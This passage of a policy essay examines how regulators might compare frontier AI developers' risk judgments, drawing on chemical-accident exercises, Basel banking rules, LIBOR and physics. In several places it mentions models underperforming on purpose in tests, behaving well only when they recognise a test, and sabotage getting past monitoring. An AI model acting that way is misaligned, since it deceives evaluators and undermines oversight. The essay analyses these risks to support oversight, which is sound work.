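Assessors also have to decide how hard to try to draw out a model's abilities in tests. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) observes that what a frontier system can do depends on its context, prompts and connected tools. A model that fails a task on the first attempt may succeed on the fiftieth with better tools, and there is no rule for when to stop. The model might also underperform on purpose. Anthropic thought Claude Opus 4.6 was too poor at deception for this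 to undermine the evidence, but another assessor might have wanted more testing first.

Developers also have to infer real-world harm from test results. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy for the model, so passing them did not show whether it had reached the company's threshold for automating research. Anthropic had to judge that itself, much as the ammonia teams had to judge how much of a spill would evaporate.

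Anyone assessing the risk of sabotage has to decide how much each of Anthropic's safeguards, such as internal monitoring, reduces it. The ammonia teams faced the same question about barriers to accidents. The ASSURANCE team that counted barriers ranked the rupture of a truck's tank among the most likely accidents because few barriers could prevent it, while the other six teams ranked it last. Lauridsen and colleagues concluded that the number of barriers is not enough to describe a risk without a judgment of how good they are. Similarly, three weak AI safeguards may protect less than one strong one.

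Finally, assessors can combine the same expert opinions in different ways. If 14 of the 16 staff in a survey like Anthropic's saw no danger and two did, one company might go with the majority while another might treat the two as a warning. Assessors can also defend different ways of averaging estimates. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 10,000. The ordinary average is about 1 in 200, which is five times the geometric mean of 1 in 1,000, a method that averages orders of magnitude.

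Some differences do not deserve this tolerance. Ziosi and colleagues distinguish problems that reflect a lack of scientific consensus from those where organisations apply an existing consensus badly. A developer that leaves a known test failure out of its risk report cannot defend the omission as a difference of method.

### Why one method for everyone could be worse

Regulators could reduce the spread by prescribing a single method, but then every developer would share its blind spots. If all six ammonia teams had relied on databases alone, no one would have counted the truck that moves off too early. The methods for estimating human error also have different weak points. Boring and colleagues report that analysts had trouble modelling errors of diagnosis consistently with THERP and rule violations with another method, HEART, and conclude that no method covers every kind of error. European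 banking law guards against shared blind spots by forbidding supervisors to push banks towards preferred methods or herd behaviour.

However, methods that look different may not be independent. In the Ispra exercise, THERP and the second method, SLIM, often gave similar answers, which might have looked like independent confirmation, but some teams had used THERP's figures to calibrate SLIM. Similarly, AI developers' risk reports could seem to confirm each other if they all relied on one public test of biological knowledge.

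Variety also helps only if somebody examines the reasons for it. Each developer acts on its own method, so if one of five methods misses a danger, the company using it may release a dangerous model even though the other four would have caught the problem. A regulator can reduce this risk by making developers explain their assumptions to one another. It can also set a standard question and let developers choose how to answer it. The European *Handbook of scenarios for assessing major chemical accident risks* takes a similar approach, providing a common set of accident scenarios for six types of dangerous substance. Eight teams from public authorities tried the scenarios on two fictitious sites.

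### When a method is chosen for its answer

A developer that wants a low risk estimate can get one without falsifying anything if a respectable method produces it. In an experiment by Zimolong, which Boring and colleagues describe, volunteers running a simulated factory failed to stop a machine for maintenance in time in 2.9% of cases. The SLIM method predicted 3.7%, while THERP predicted 2.4% or 1.6%, depending on which of two adjustments the analyst made. An analyst could have reported 1.6%, little more than half the true rate, and defended every step. This becomes easier as honest disagreement in a field widens.

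A regulator needs a way to tell whether a methodological choice is legitimate. One test is whether the developer fixed it in advance. Before testing a model, the company could write down which scenarios it will consider, how many attempts the model will get at each task, and what result would change its mind. Otherwise, it could wait for the results and then pick the method that gives the answer it wants. But AI tests go out of date quickly, so developers also need to be able to change their methods. When a developer does, it could report the result under both the old method and the new one. If every change lowered its risk estimate, it would need to explain why.

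The developer should also justify the choice with evidence that does not depend on which answer it prefers. If it claims that monitoring would catch most sabotage, it could have staff imitate sabotage and count how often monitoring catches it. Lauridsen and colleagues recommend that analysts state their assumptions clearly enough for the authorities to trace and evaluate them, though they admit that listing every assumption is difficult.

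A third test is whether the developer would judge a rival's system the same way. If it dismisses its own model's success on a hacking test as artificial but calls the same success by a competitor's model alarming, its objection to the hacking test is hard to take seriously. Checking this requires developers to judge systems other than their own.

A company can still pass two of these tests with a lenient method if it chose the method years ago and applies it to everyone. Only the demand for evidence would expose the leniency, and the evidence may not settle some questions, such as how well success in a model evaluation predicts real harm. In those cases the regulator has no grounds for alleging bad faith, but it could still require a margin of safety, as the Basel rules do when a bank's data are poor.

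## The case that peers can all be wrong together

A lenient method is hard to detect once every developer uses it. Bank supervisors look for the institution whose estimate is far from the rest, and those who would tolerate some disagreement ask how large a gap to allow. Both treat the middle of the group as a reasonable reference point. If all developers underestimate a risk by the same factor, the middle is too low by that factor as well, and no developer stands out. This shared optimism is worse than one firm's leniency because it affects every model on the market.

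### Why the shared error cancels

Suppose several developers estimate the yearly chance that a certain system causes a catastrophe. Such estimates tend to differ by large factors, so it is convenient to write them as powers of ten: 1 in 1,000 is −3, and 1 in 10,000 is −4. Each judgment is then a sum of three parts, one of which is an error that all the developers make:

judgment = truth + shared error + own error

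The truth and the shared error are the same for everyone, so the median of the group is:

group median = truth + shared error + median of the own errors

Subtracting the second line from the first gives each developer's distance from the group:

judgment − group median = own error − median of the own errors

The shared error and the true risk both cancel out. A supervisor can therefore calculate these distances without knowing how dangerous the system is, which makes comparison attractive where outcomes are rare. But the distances provide no information about the shared error, and neither does any other statistic that depends only on the differences between developers, such as the range, the standard deviation or the ranking.

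In the following example, the true risk is 1 in 1,000. In the first case, the four developers' judgments centre on that figure. In the second, each judgment is a tenth of what it was in the first.

| Developer | First case | Second case | Distance from the median in both cases, in powers of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | +1 |
| B | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0 |
| C | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0 |
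| D | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | −2 |

In both cases the range is three powers of ten, the standard deviation is about 1.26, and D is about 1.4 standard deviations below the mean. In its trading studies, the Basel Committee instead used the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. That measure would also be the same in both cases, because dividing every probability by ten divides both the standard deviation and the mean by ten. A supervisor would rightly question D in both cases, but would also wrongly conclude in the second case that B and C were sound.

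The second set of figures is lower, but only a supervisor who already knew the risk would recognise this as a sign of error. We would see judgments centred on 1 in 10,000 if the risk were 1 in 10,000 and the group had no shared error, but also if the risk were 1 in 1,000 and everyone's estimate was ten times too low.

Chemists have the same problem with proficiency tests, in which many laboratories analyse the same material and the organisers compare the results. Thompson, in *On matrix reference materials characterised by proficiency test*, divides each result into the true value, a bias common to all the laboratories, the laboratory's own bias and random variation. With many laboratories, the last two largely average out. The common bias remains in the consensus in full, and the organisers cannot tell from the results how big it is.

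Recruiting more developers would not correct an error they all share, and could give false confidence. If the developers' independent errors have a standard deviation of one power of ten, the standard error is half a power of ten for the average of four judgments and a tenth for the average of 100. A tenfold shared error would shift both averages equally, but the average of 100 would appear five times as precise.

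### Accurate outliers and misleading agreement

In the second case, developer A is exactly right but looks alarmist. A supervisor that worried only about low estimates would leave A alone, but A's own managers might ask why the company was delaying a product that its rivals considered ten times safer.

Barclays was in a similar position during the financial crisis. LIBOR was a benchmark interest rate based on what a panel of large banks said it would cost them to borrow from other banks. A bank that submitted a high figure could appear to be in trouble. According to an order against Barclays by the CFTC (2012), which regulates derivatives markets in the United States, the bank's senior submitter of dollar rates thought in August 2007 that several other banks' figures were "unrealistically low". In September, Bloomberg asked in an article what was wrong at Barclays, partly because its figures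 were so high. Senior managers then told the submitters to stay within ten basis points (0.1 percentage points) of the other banks.

On 29 November, Barclays' submitters thought 5.50% was the right figure for one length of loan. That would have put the bank 20 basis points above the rest of the panel, so after a telephone discussion with managers it submitted 5.30%, the same as another bank. Anyone who judged the submissions by how closely they agreed would have preferred 5.30%, although Barclays' own experts thought it was wrong.

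AI developers could face a similar temptation after the first round of a comparison, once they knew roughly where the median was. Keeping the results confidential would remove the pressure from the press, but not the pressure inside each company to match its competitors.

Assessors can also converge on a wrong answer without anyone intending to mislead. *Escape from Zanzibar* (Isaac, 2022) describes how measurements of the speed of light between 1935 and 1941 agreed closely on a value about 17 kilometres per second too low. Eight results from six investigators using four different methods agreed with one another about twice as well as their stated margins of error implied. The physicist Birge, who had used the measurements to recommend a standard value, attributed this in 1957 to how experimenters check their work. When their first results are far from the accepted value, they keep looking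 for mistakes until the results come close to it, and then stop. An AI developer that stopped looking for a dangerous ability as soon as its results matched its rivals' would make the same mistake.

Organisers can make this worse when they send odd results back for checking. Thompson points out that they are likely to accept a revision that moves towards the consensus and ignore one that moves away. The Basel Committee's analysts also asked banks to check their outliers, and these checks mostly cleared up misread instructions. An organiser of an AI exercise could reduce the bias by also asking some developers near the median to recheck their work.

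If assessors agree more closely than their own margins of error would justify, that is a warning sign. Under European law, bank supervisors must already pay attention to unusually low diversity. But assessors can often share an error without showing this sign. In the example of the four developers, the shared error does not change the spread.

Estimates can converge without becoming more accurate. European banks' estimates of the probability of default have moved closer together since 2015, but the better evidence that they are sound is that, on average, they were higher than actual default rates over ten years. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes to check their judgments against, so a regulator that saw those judgments converge would not know whether they were becoming more accurate.

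### What banks missed before 2008

Before the financial crisis, banks underestimated their trading risk at the same time. *The Turner Review*, which Britain's Financial Services Authority published in 2009, explains why their models had the same weaknesses. Banks often estimated value-at-risk (VaR) from about 12 months of prices, so a year of stable prices led to low estimates of future risk. In spring 2007, VaR measures showed low risk even though the financial system was in great danger.

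A longer price history would probably not have been enough. The models often used a normal distribution, or bell curve, for price changes, which makes extreme changes very rare. During the crisis, prices often moved by amounts that were almost impossible under the models. The models also relied on the assumptions that a bank's trades were too small to move the market and that other firms would act independently. These assumptions can be reasonable for one bank on an ordinary day, but they fail when many banks react to the same news by selling the same assets.

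In July 2009 the Basel Committee noted that most banks' trading losses in the crisis had significantly exceeded the minimum capital that the market-risk rules required. It responded by requiring banks to calculate stressed VaR as well. Comparing the banks' models in 2007 might not have revealed the problem, because banks that put data from the same calm year into similar models would probably have produced similar estimates. Supervisors might have found that agreement reassuring.

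Market prices from those years also ranked banks sensibly but got the overall level of risk wrong. A credit default swap (CDS) pays out if a borrower defaults, so it costs more when traders think default is more likely. *The Turner Review* found that CDS prices before the crash were moderately good at showing which banks were riskier. For example, they suggested that Northern Rock, which suffered a run by its depositors in 2007, was riskier than other banks. Yet prices for the sector as a whole suggested that risk was at a historic low. A supervisor comparing banks by these prices could have identified Northern Rock as riskier and still concluded that banking in general was safe.

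### A floor that does not move with the banks

A December 2017 reform set a floor on a bank's risk-weighted assets at 72.5% of the standardised figure. The Basel Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) explains that, under this output floor, a bank that uses its own models can reduce its risk-weighted assets by at most 27.5%.

Suppose three banks would each have risk-weighted assets of 100 under the standardised approach, while their own models give 80, 84 and 90. Then all three models become more optimistic and the figures fall by a quarter, to 60, 63 and 67.5. The highest is still 12.5% above the lowest, so a comparison between the banks would show no change. The floor would still raise all three to 72.5, because regulators set the standardised risk weights, which do not fall when the banks' models become more optimistic.

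An outside anchor is any standard of correctness that does not come from the assessors' own judgments. The floor is a crude one because it does not measure the true risk, and the standardised weights may be wrong too. If a faulty model had lowered the bank at 90 to 73, the floor would not have prevented this. The Committee said it made the reform mainly because risk weights differed between banks by more than the riskiness of their assets could explain, and because banks had an incentive to minimise those weights. Protection against a shared error was a useful side effect.

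The reform also restricted internal models for assets that rarely default, which the Committee thought banks could not model reliably. For example, banks may no longer use internal models to set the capital for shares they hold outside the trading book, and they may no longer estimate every input themselves for loans to large companies. AI catastrophes are even rarer than these defaults. If the Committee's reasoning carries over, a regulator should not let a developer's own estimate of catastrophic risk alone determine its safeguards, even if its peers closely agree.

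A floor provides an outside check only if its inputs also come from outside the firms it applies to. The Basel Committee's earlier floor for complex credit portfolios failed this condition because it relied on the banks' own estimates of default and loss. Similarly, a rule requiring every AI developer to assume at least half the risk its own tests indicate would give little protection if those tests had missed the danger.

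### Why AI developers might share optimism

Competition pushes every developer towards the verdict that lets it release its model. Thompson can treat laboratories' own biases as averaging out to zero, since some will be too high and others too low, but commercial pressure lowers every developer's risk estimate. If it leads four developers to divide their estimates by 2, 4, 4 and 8, a comparison will show that the first is twice as cautious as the median and the last is half as cautious, but not that the median itself has been divided by four.

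Developers also draw on the same people and ideas. Researchers move between the companies and read one another's papers, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. This helps good methods spread, but it also means a threat scenario nobody in a small field has thought of will be missing from every risk report.

Developers can also all be wrong because they rely on the same kind of test. Suppose every developer judges how much a model could help with biological weapons by asking it written questions. If amateurs fail mainly because they lack laboratory skills, and the model can coach them by looking at photographs of their work, all the developers will miss the danger. A common-portfolio exercise could add to the problem, because an error in the shared file would affect every developer.

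The system under test may also cause a shared error. Bengio and colleagues reported that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could mislead every assessor who tests it in a recognisable way. It could do so even if the assessors worked separately and had nothing to gain from a low risk estimate.

### Policies that measure risk against rivals

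Some developers' policies make one company's safeguards depend on another's. Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to some baseline, such as a world in which nobody has access to AI. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined the 13 safety frameworks that organisations had published by October 2025 and found that at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models as a baseline.

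The clauses differed considerably. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 said the company might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. It would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allowed an adjustment only if the company had rigorously confirmed the situation and judged that the overall risk of severe harm would not meaningfully increase. OpenAI also promised to announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

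In its September 2025 framework, Google DeepMind said it might adjust its security levels if a model's capabilities did not differ meaningfully from those of public models with weaker security. Microsoft considered what a model added to existing tools, including models anyone could download. Amazon did not name other models, but its reference to existing tools might have covered them.

Meta built a comparison with other models into its threshold by counting a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied this in practice. Taken literally, the definition can lead two honest developers to the same misleading verdict. If two models could each guide an amateur through making a weapon, neither is necessary while the other exists, so both developers would judge their own model not critical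 and neither would report the danger.

These clauses have a sensible rationale, since costly safeguards on a second dangerous model may do little to protect the public if the first is already easy to get. But a company that relaxes its safeguards for this reason has to be right that the rival's model is as capable as it thinks, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own would not add meaningfully to total risk. Williams and colleagues point out that public descriptions of a model may exaggerate its performance, and that companies may keep some safeguards secret. Both can make relaxing safeguards look more justified than it is. Companies may also overrate their own safeguards and underrate their competitors'.

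Even an accurate assessment of the rival may not be enough. Someone looking for help with a weapon may not know which model is the most dangerous, or may combine two models with different strengths. For accidents, the number of users matters, so a second poorly protected model harms more people. The risk of losing control of a model can also add up. If each of five models has an independent 1% chance of causing such an event, the chance that at least one does is about 4.9%, although each company could call its own share small.

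Williams and colleagues describe two ways in which standards could fall industry-wide. One careless company could prompt the others to lower their safeguards quickly, or many small relaxations could accumulate without anyone noticing. In either case, the developers' safeguards might remain similar throughout, so comparing them would reveal no outlier. OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's offers some protection. If every company made and kept such a promise, none could use the clause to fall below the lowest existing standard, though they could all still settle just above it.

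A regulator that compares risk judgments can avoid part of this problem by specifying the baseline. It could ask each developer to estimate both the total danger from a system and the danger it adds to what rivals already offer, since the added danger can be low even when the total is high.

### Reasons to doubt a large shared error

The algebra proves that comparison cannot detect a shared error, but it does not prove that AI developers have one, and their incentives differ. Williams and colleagues note that a company known for safety may find it easier to attract customers, partners and staff, which gives it a reason to be cautious. A company that lets anyone download its models has more to lose than other developers from a finding that those models need strict access controls.

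Some developers also publicise danger, as Anthropic did when it raised its misalignment rating and OpenAI did when it slowed the release of Astra. Critics accuse some companies of exaggerating such dangers to make their products seem powerful, or to encourage rules that smaller competitors could not afford to follow. If only some companies exaggerate, their errors differ in direction from those of the others, and comparison would reveal part of them. If all of them exaggerate, they share an error of overstating risk, and comparison would miss that too.

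A company can warn about future AI and still be optimistic about the model it wants to release this month, so its public warnings are weak evidence about its risk judgments. Delaying a profitable release is better evidence because it costs the company money.

Thompson gives a more general reason to trust agreement. In chemistry, a clear consensus means that the laboratories are either right or share a bias, and they have usually reduced any such bias to a negligible level while developing their methods. If methods based on different physical principles also agree, there is little reason to suspect a shared bias. This is a good argument for chemistry, although measurements of the speed of light show that it can fail. It is weaker for AI risk, where developers have no agreed methods and have not been able to check their estimates against known catastrophe rates. Thompson also warns that laboratories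 tend to settle on a single preferred method over time, and then nobody can test for that method's remaining bias.

### Possible outside anchors

A regulator that wants to detect shared optimism needs evidence from outside the group. The table lists the main candidates.

| Outside anchor | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Later outcomes, including near misses | Whether the group's past estimates were too low on average | Catastrophes are too rare to count, and near misses need interpretation |
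| Models or files with planted flaws | How often the whole group misses a danger that is certainly present | Real dangers may be harder to find than planted ones |
| Independent assessments | Whether people with nothing to gain reach a higher figure | They may rely on the developers' tests and ideas |
| Trials with human volunteers | How much a model helps beginners with a harmless version of a dangerous task | The harmless version may leave out the hardest step |
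| Staged attacks on safeguards | Whether filters and monitoring stop as much as developers assume | Real attackers may have more time or better methods |
| A minimum standard set by the regulator | Whether the whole group has fallen below a level fixed in advance | The standard may be wrong or out of date |

Share prices and insurance premiums may not be reliable additions to the table, even though investors and insurers lose money if they are wrong. Bank investors had money at stake in 2007 too, and CDS prices still did not reflect the danger. Investors in AI companies may also get much of their information from the developers' own risk reports.

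If a regulator knows the right answer in even one case, it can estimate the group's error in that case by comparing the group median with that answer. For example, if the median developer estimates that a monitoring system would miss 1 in 1,000 sabotage attempts, but staff simulating sabotage get past it 1 time in 50, the group's estimate was 20 times too low.

Physicists exposed the error in the accepted speed of light in a similar way. Isaac describes how Carl Aslakson, who worked on radar for surveying, had a network of distances calculated from the travel time of radar signals. Surveyors had also measured a few of these distances on the ground, and the two sets disagreed. After checking the equipment and the calculations, Aslakson worked out which speed of light would make them match and got almost exactly today's value. A few ground measurements could correct the whole network because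 every radar distance relied on the same wrong speed. Developers' errors may be less uniform. A group that is 20 times too optimistic about monitoring may be accurate about biological weapons, or even further off, so a regulator would need an anchor for each kind of harm.

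## The case that developers' claims are still too vague to compare

A regulator must know what each developer claimed before it can check developers' risk judgments against an outside anchor or against one another. According to Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, such checks are not yet possible for the risk that humanity loses control of AI, because companies' claims about that risk are too general to verify or disprove cleanly and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Companies do publish results from alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the models safer or only better at the tests.

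Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it is too early to talk about verification and auditing. The industry will probably need shared technical standards for managing the risk, but nobody can write good ones without knowing how large the risk is now, what companies are doing about it and how well that works. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish far more evidence, and outside investigators to produce their own by forming and testing hypotheses about the risk. The evidence should be detailed enough for readers to reach their own conclusions. Rival companies could then copy safety methods that work, which they struggle to share privately for legal and social reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from fast progress than the companies' staff do, could help set standards. Evaluators would also find it harder to hide leniency toward a company.

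If Cotra is right, a comparison run today could produce meaningless agreement. Suppose four developers all call the risk of losing control of their models "low". The first means that its models are not capable enough to escape control, the second that its monitoring would catch them if they tried, the third that nothing will go wrong before its next report in three months, and the fourth that its model adds little to the danger from its rivals' models. The answers would show no spread, even though the developers answered different questions.

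Claims about biological weapons are a fairer test of whether developers' claims are too vague to compare, because several developers have written thresholds for this danger and use some of the same tests. If their conclusions are hard to compare even here, their conclusions about loss of control will be harder to compare.

### Five developers on biological weapons

OpenAI and Anthropic have published verdicts that sound like opposites. In July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate other software, and treated it as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 described the catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons as low, though not negligible. The table shows the basis for each verdict.

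| | OpenAI on ChatGPT agent | Anthropic on Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm | The model could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain a weapon with catastrophic potential, and deploy it |
| Has the model crossed it? | No definitive evidence, but OpenAI acts as if it has | Hard to say with full confidence, but Anthropic acts as if it has |
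| Safeguards | Those that go with High capability | Filters, access controls, rewards for reporting flaws, quick fixes when users get round the filters, and protection against theft |
| What the verdict describes | The model's ability | The risk that remains with the safeguards in place |
| Verdict | High | Low, but not negligible |

Most of this difference is in wording. Neither company could rule out that its model would help a novice, so both applied stronger safeguards. OpenAI then reported the capability that had worried it, while Anthropic reported the risk it thought remained after the safeguards. A regulator who compared the two verdicts directly would have recorded a disagreement that did not exist.

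A high rating from OpenAI also doesn't mean that the company will hold a model back. *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra opens by announcing both the model's release and its Critical rating for cyberattacks. The overview lists the seven most important facts about the model's safety, and none of them concerns biological weapons. It refers readers to the full system card for more, so the omission doesn't show whether OpenAI rates that risk high or low.

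Other differences are substantive. OpenAI's High threshold, as quoted by the technology news site BGR in June 2025, required only that a model help novices create biological or chemical "threats". A model that could help someone grow a pathogen but not spread it might meet that threshold without meeting Anthropic's, which includes deploying the weapon. OpenAI's definition refers to novices with "basic relevant training", whereas Anthropic's gives the example of someone with an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. A physics graduate would fit Anthropic's definition but perhaps not OpenAI's. Neither definition gives a number of deaths.

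The two companies also acted at different times. Anthropic first deployed models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025, according to The Next Web, and it released Claude Opus 4 that month. In June OpenAI still placed o3, released in April, below High. Anthropic may have had a more capable model, a lower threshold or more cautious staff, and readers cannot tell which from the verdicts alone.

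Even a single company's wording varies. In the summary of its September document, Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 has the capabilities in the table. Later it says this is difficult to state with full confidence, and after describing the automated tests it concludes only that the model "may" have crossed the threshold. For the less capable Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic instead described the extra help the model gives would-be attackers as limited. The company's verdict can be about an ability, a remaining risk or an amount of help, depending on the document.

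Anthropic also has a higher threshold, for new kinds of weapon. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed this threshold, but called the judgment much less clear than before. It reached the same conclusion for Mythos 5.1 on mixed evidence. In one exercise, teams with and without specialists in plant disease used the model to plan a defence of crops against an engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. But no expert who tested the model for misuse rated it equal to a world-leading expert. Testers found that it rarely produced new ideas and that non-experts often missed its mistakes.

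Anthropic gave more weight to the weaknesses. Another developer could have concluded from the same results that the model had replaced the specialists, because the threshold does not specify how much of their work a model must take over. Anthropic restricted access to the model's more sensitive biology skills, as it had with Mythos 5, but a regulator who looked only at the verdict would miss that caution.

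Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are even harder to fit into the table. Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on chemical and biological tests next to those of earlier Gemini models. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that readers could see that the model had improved but not whether its scores were worrying. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that Gemini was ahead on three tests and possibly level on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one of the six.

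According to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Meta describes its threat scenarios more concretely than most companies. But Meta's threshold depends on what other models can already do and Anthropic's does not, so the two companies are judging different things. xAI put specific capability thresholds in its draft framework but removed them from the final version in August 2025. It also released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that usually contains test results, despite promising in its framework to share those results. A regulator comparing published verdicts at the time would have had to leave xAI out.

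### Why words like "unlikely" have no average

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how a developer can build a verdict out of words. Mowshowitz quotes the main claims in its section on misalignment. Anthropic divides the risk into parts: misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. For each part:

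risk = chance that it occurs × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic then fills in the formula mostly with words. It considers unknown, severe misalignment across many situations "very unlikely", and thinks safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from it. It calls the expected harm from misalignment limited to particular situations "low", though with less confidence, and considers prevention "likely". It also calls the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment "low". Anthropic combined these judgments into the "very low" rating that it then raised to "low".

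Two defensible readings of the same words can produce very different estimates of expected harm. Suppose "very unlikely" means a 1% chance of catastrophe and "somewhat likely" means that safeguards would prevent 80% of the harm. The expected harm is then 0.2% of the full catastrophe. If the words mean 5% and 60% instead, it is 2%, or ten times as much.

Putting a number on each claim would not be enough, because the claims depend on one another. Anthropic considers it unlikely that its models are good at acting covertly, but acknowledges that several of its other claims would fail if they were. Anyone who multiplied the numbers as if the claims were independent would understate the risk that the claims fail together.

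Averaging such words across companies can also mislead. Suppose developer A calls an event "very unlikely" and means 1 in 20, while developer B calls it "unlikely" and means 1 in 100. A regulator who scored the words as 1 and 2 would identify A as the optimist, although A's probability is five times B's. Taking the median would not help, since it also assumes that everyone uses the same scale. Mowshowitz notes that no strict definition separates "very low" from "low" or "medium", and would be inclined to call the misalignment risk medium. He may see more danger than Anthropic does, or he may only be using the words differently.

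When a developer gives numbers, a critic can say exactly where they disagree, even if the ranges are wide. Mowshowitz reports that, for new biological weapons, Anthropic put the chance that each potential attacker would try to develop one at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt would succeed at 1–10%, and the chance that someone would then use the weapon at 5–20% per decade. Multiplied together, these give an enormous range for each attacker, from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500 per decade. Mowshowitz thought the chance of use was far too low and asked how many attackers Anthropic had in mind. Ten attackers would give the company's high-end total of 1 in 50 per decade.

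### What reviewers found in frameworks and test reports

To check how precise developers' policies are, Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The scores measure written commitments rather than safety, and companies may do more or less than they commit to. Anthropic's score is based on its May 2025 policy, not its current one. The researchers also chose a demanding standard for a young field.

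The scores for risk analysis matter most for comparing verdicts, because they cover how a company defines the risk it will accept and how it measures whether it has stayed within that limit. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company matching the best of the 12 companies on every criterion would score 75% for governance but only 39% for risk analysis. A regulator that told companies to copy one another could therefore improve their governance considerably, but their risk analysis much less.

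Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, and no framework gave probabilities for the scenarios it described. Two companies can both report that a model is below such a threshold while accepting very different amounts of risk.

The evidence behind the verdicts is also hard to compare. Reed and colleagues used STREAM, a checklist of what outsiders need to know about a chemical or biological test, to examine the spring 2025 reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report fully met eight of the 23 criteria, and at least one partly met another eight, but none met the remaining seven. No report gave an example question from a test or a full account of how the company had drawn out the model's abilities, such as the prompts and computing power it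 used. None stated concretely which results would have led to a different conclusion, so a reader could not tell how close the company had come to one.

All three companies used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model has to find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. Google DeepMind published margins of error but no expert scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic published expert scores but no margins of error. OpenAI asked its models to pick one correct answer per question, and its report showed no progress from o1 to o3, which both scored 59%. SecureBio, which developed the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

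Small changes in how a company runs a test can reverse the ranking of two models. When Anthropic updated its software for the same virology test in 2026, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic reasonably regards these differences as too small to matter. But a regulator who used such scores to rank models from different companies could mistake differences in test software for differences between the models.

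Reed and colleagues think developers could fix many of the gaps by copying the best parts of one another's reports. For details that could help an attacker or a competitor, they suggest removing the dangerous parts or letting an independent party see everything and vouch for it. Cotra's call for public evidence therefore needs more exceptions for biological weapons than for loss of control.

### What a template would have to fix

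Supporters of comparison can reply that banks' figures were not comparable either until supervisors told banks what to calculate. In its trading studies, the Basel Committee specified the trades, the dates and the measure instead of waiting for banks to develop a common language.

Anthropic (2026) has proposed requiring frontier developers to test for a defined set of catastrophic risks, including biological weapons, and to answer to a government agency. Naming the risks would help, but two developers could still answer different questions about the same risk. A template would have to specify at least six things.

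| What to fix | What current wording leaves open | Example for biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | How many deaths are "severe" or "catastrophic" | At least 1,000 deaths from one attack with a known pathogen |
| Time window | Whether "low" covers three months or ten years | The 12 months after release |
| Deployment | Who can use the model, and in which version | The public version, with the expected number of users |
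| Attacker | What skills, money and help a "novice" has | One person with a biology degree, €50,000 and no laboratory job |
| Safeguards | Which are in place, and how well they work | One answer with no safeguards and one with a listed set |
| Form of the answer | What "low" or "unlikely" means | A range of probabilities, and a result that would change it |

Deployment matters because companies may offer one model in several versions. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Anthropic offers Fable to the public with strict filters and Mythos to vetted users with looser ones, so a single risk judgment for both would combine two different risks.

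A regulator would need to ask several questions about the attacker. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* assesses only individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to cause an epidemic, and treats anthrax and state weapons programmes as needing separate analysis. Developers would also have to state what they assume about practical skill. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments are falsely reassuring when they rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier, meaning know-how that people supposedly cannot get from written instructions. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. A developer that agrees with them will report a higher risk than one that does not, and the template should make this substantive disagreement visible.

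The template should also ask for evidence that safeguards are switched on. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on 133 million chats between contractors and its models from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic has since changed its rating for February from "very low" to "low", as Mowshowitz notes. If the company had given one answer assuming the filters were running and another assuming they were not, outsiders could have seen how much the gap in coverage might matter.

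Where developers cannot honestly give a probability, they could use a scale with a written definition for each level. Anthropic's expert testers already rate a model's help with weapons from 0 (no better than textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). Two chemistry experts found Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. The written definitions make it much more likely that the experts disagreed about the model than about the meaning of a word.

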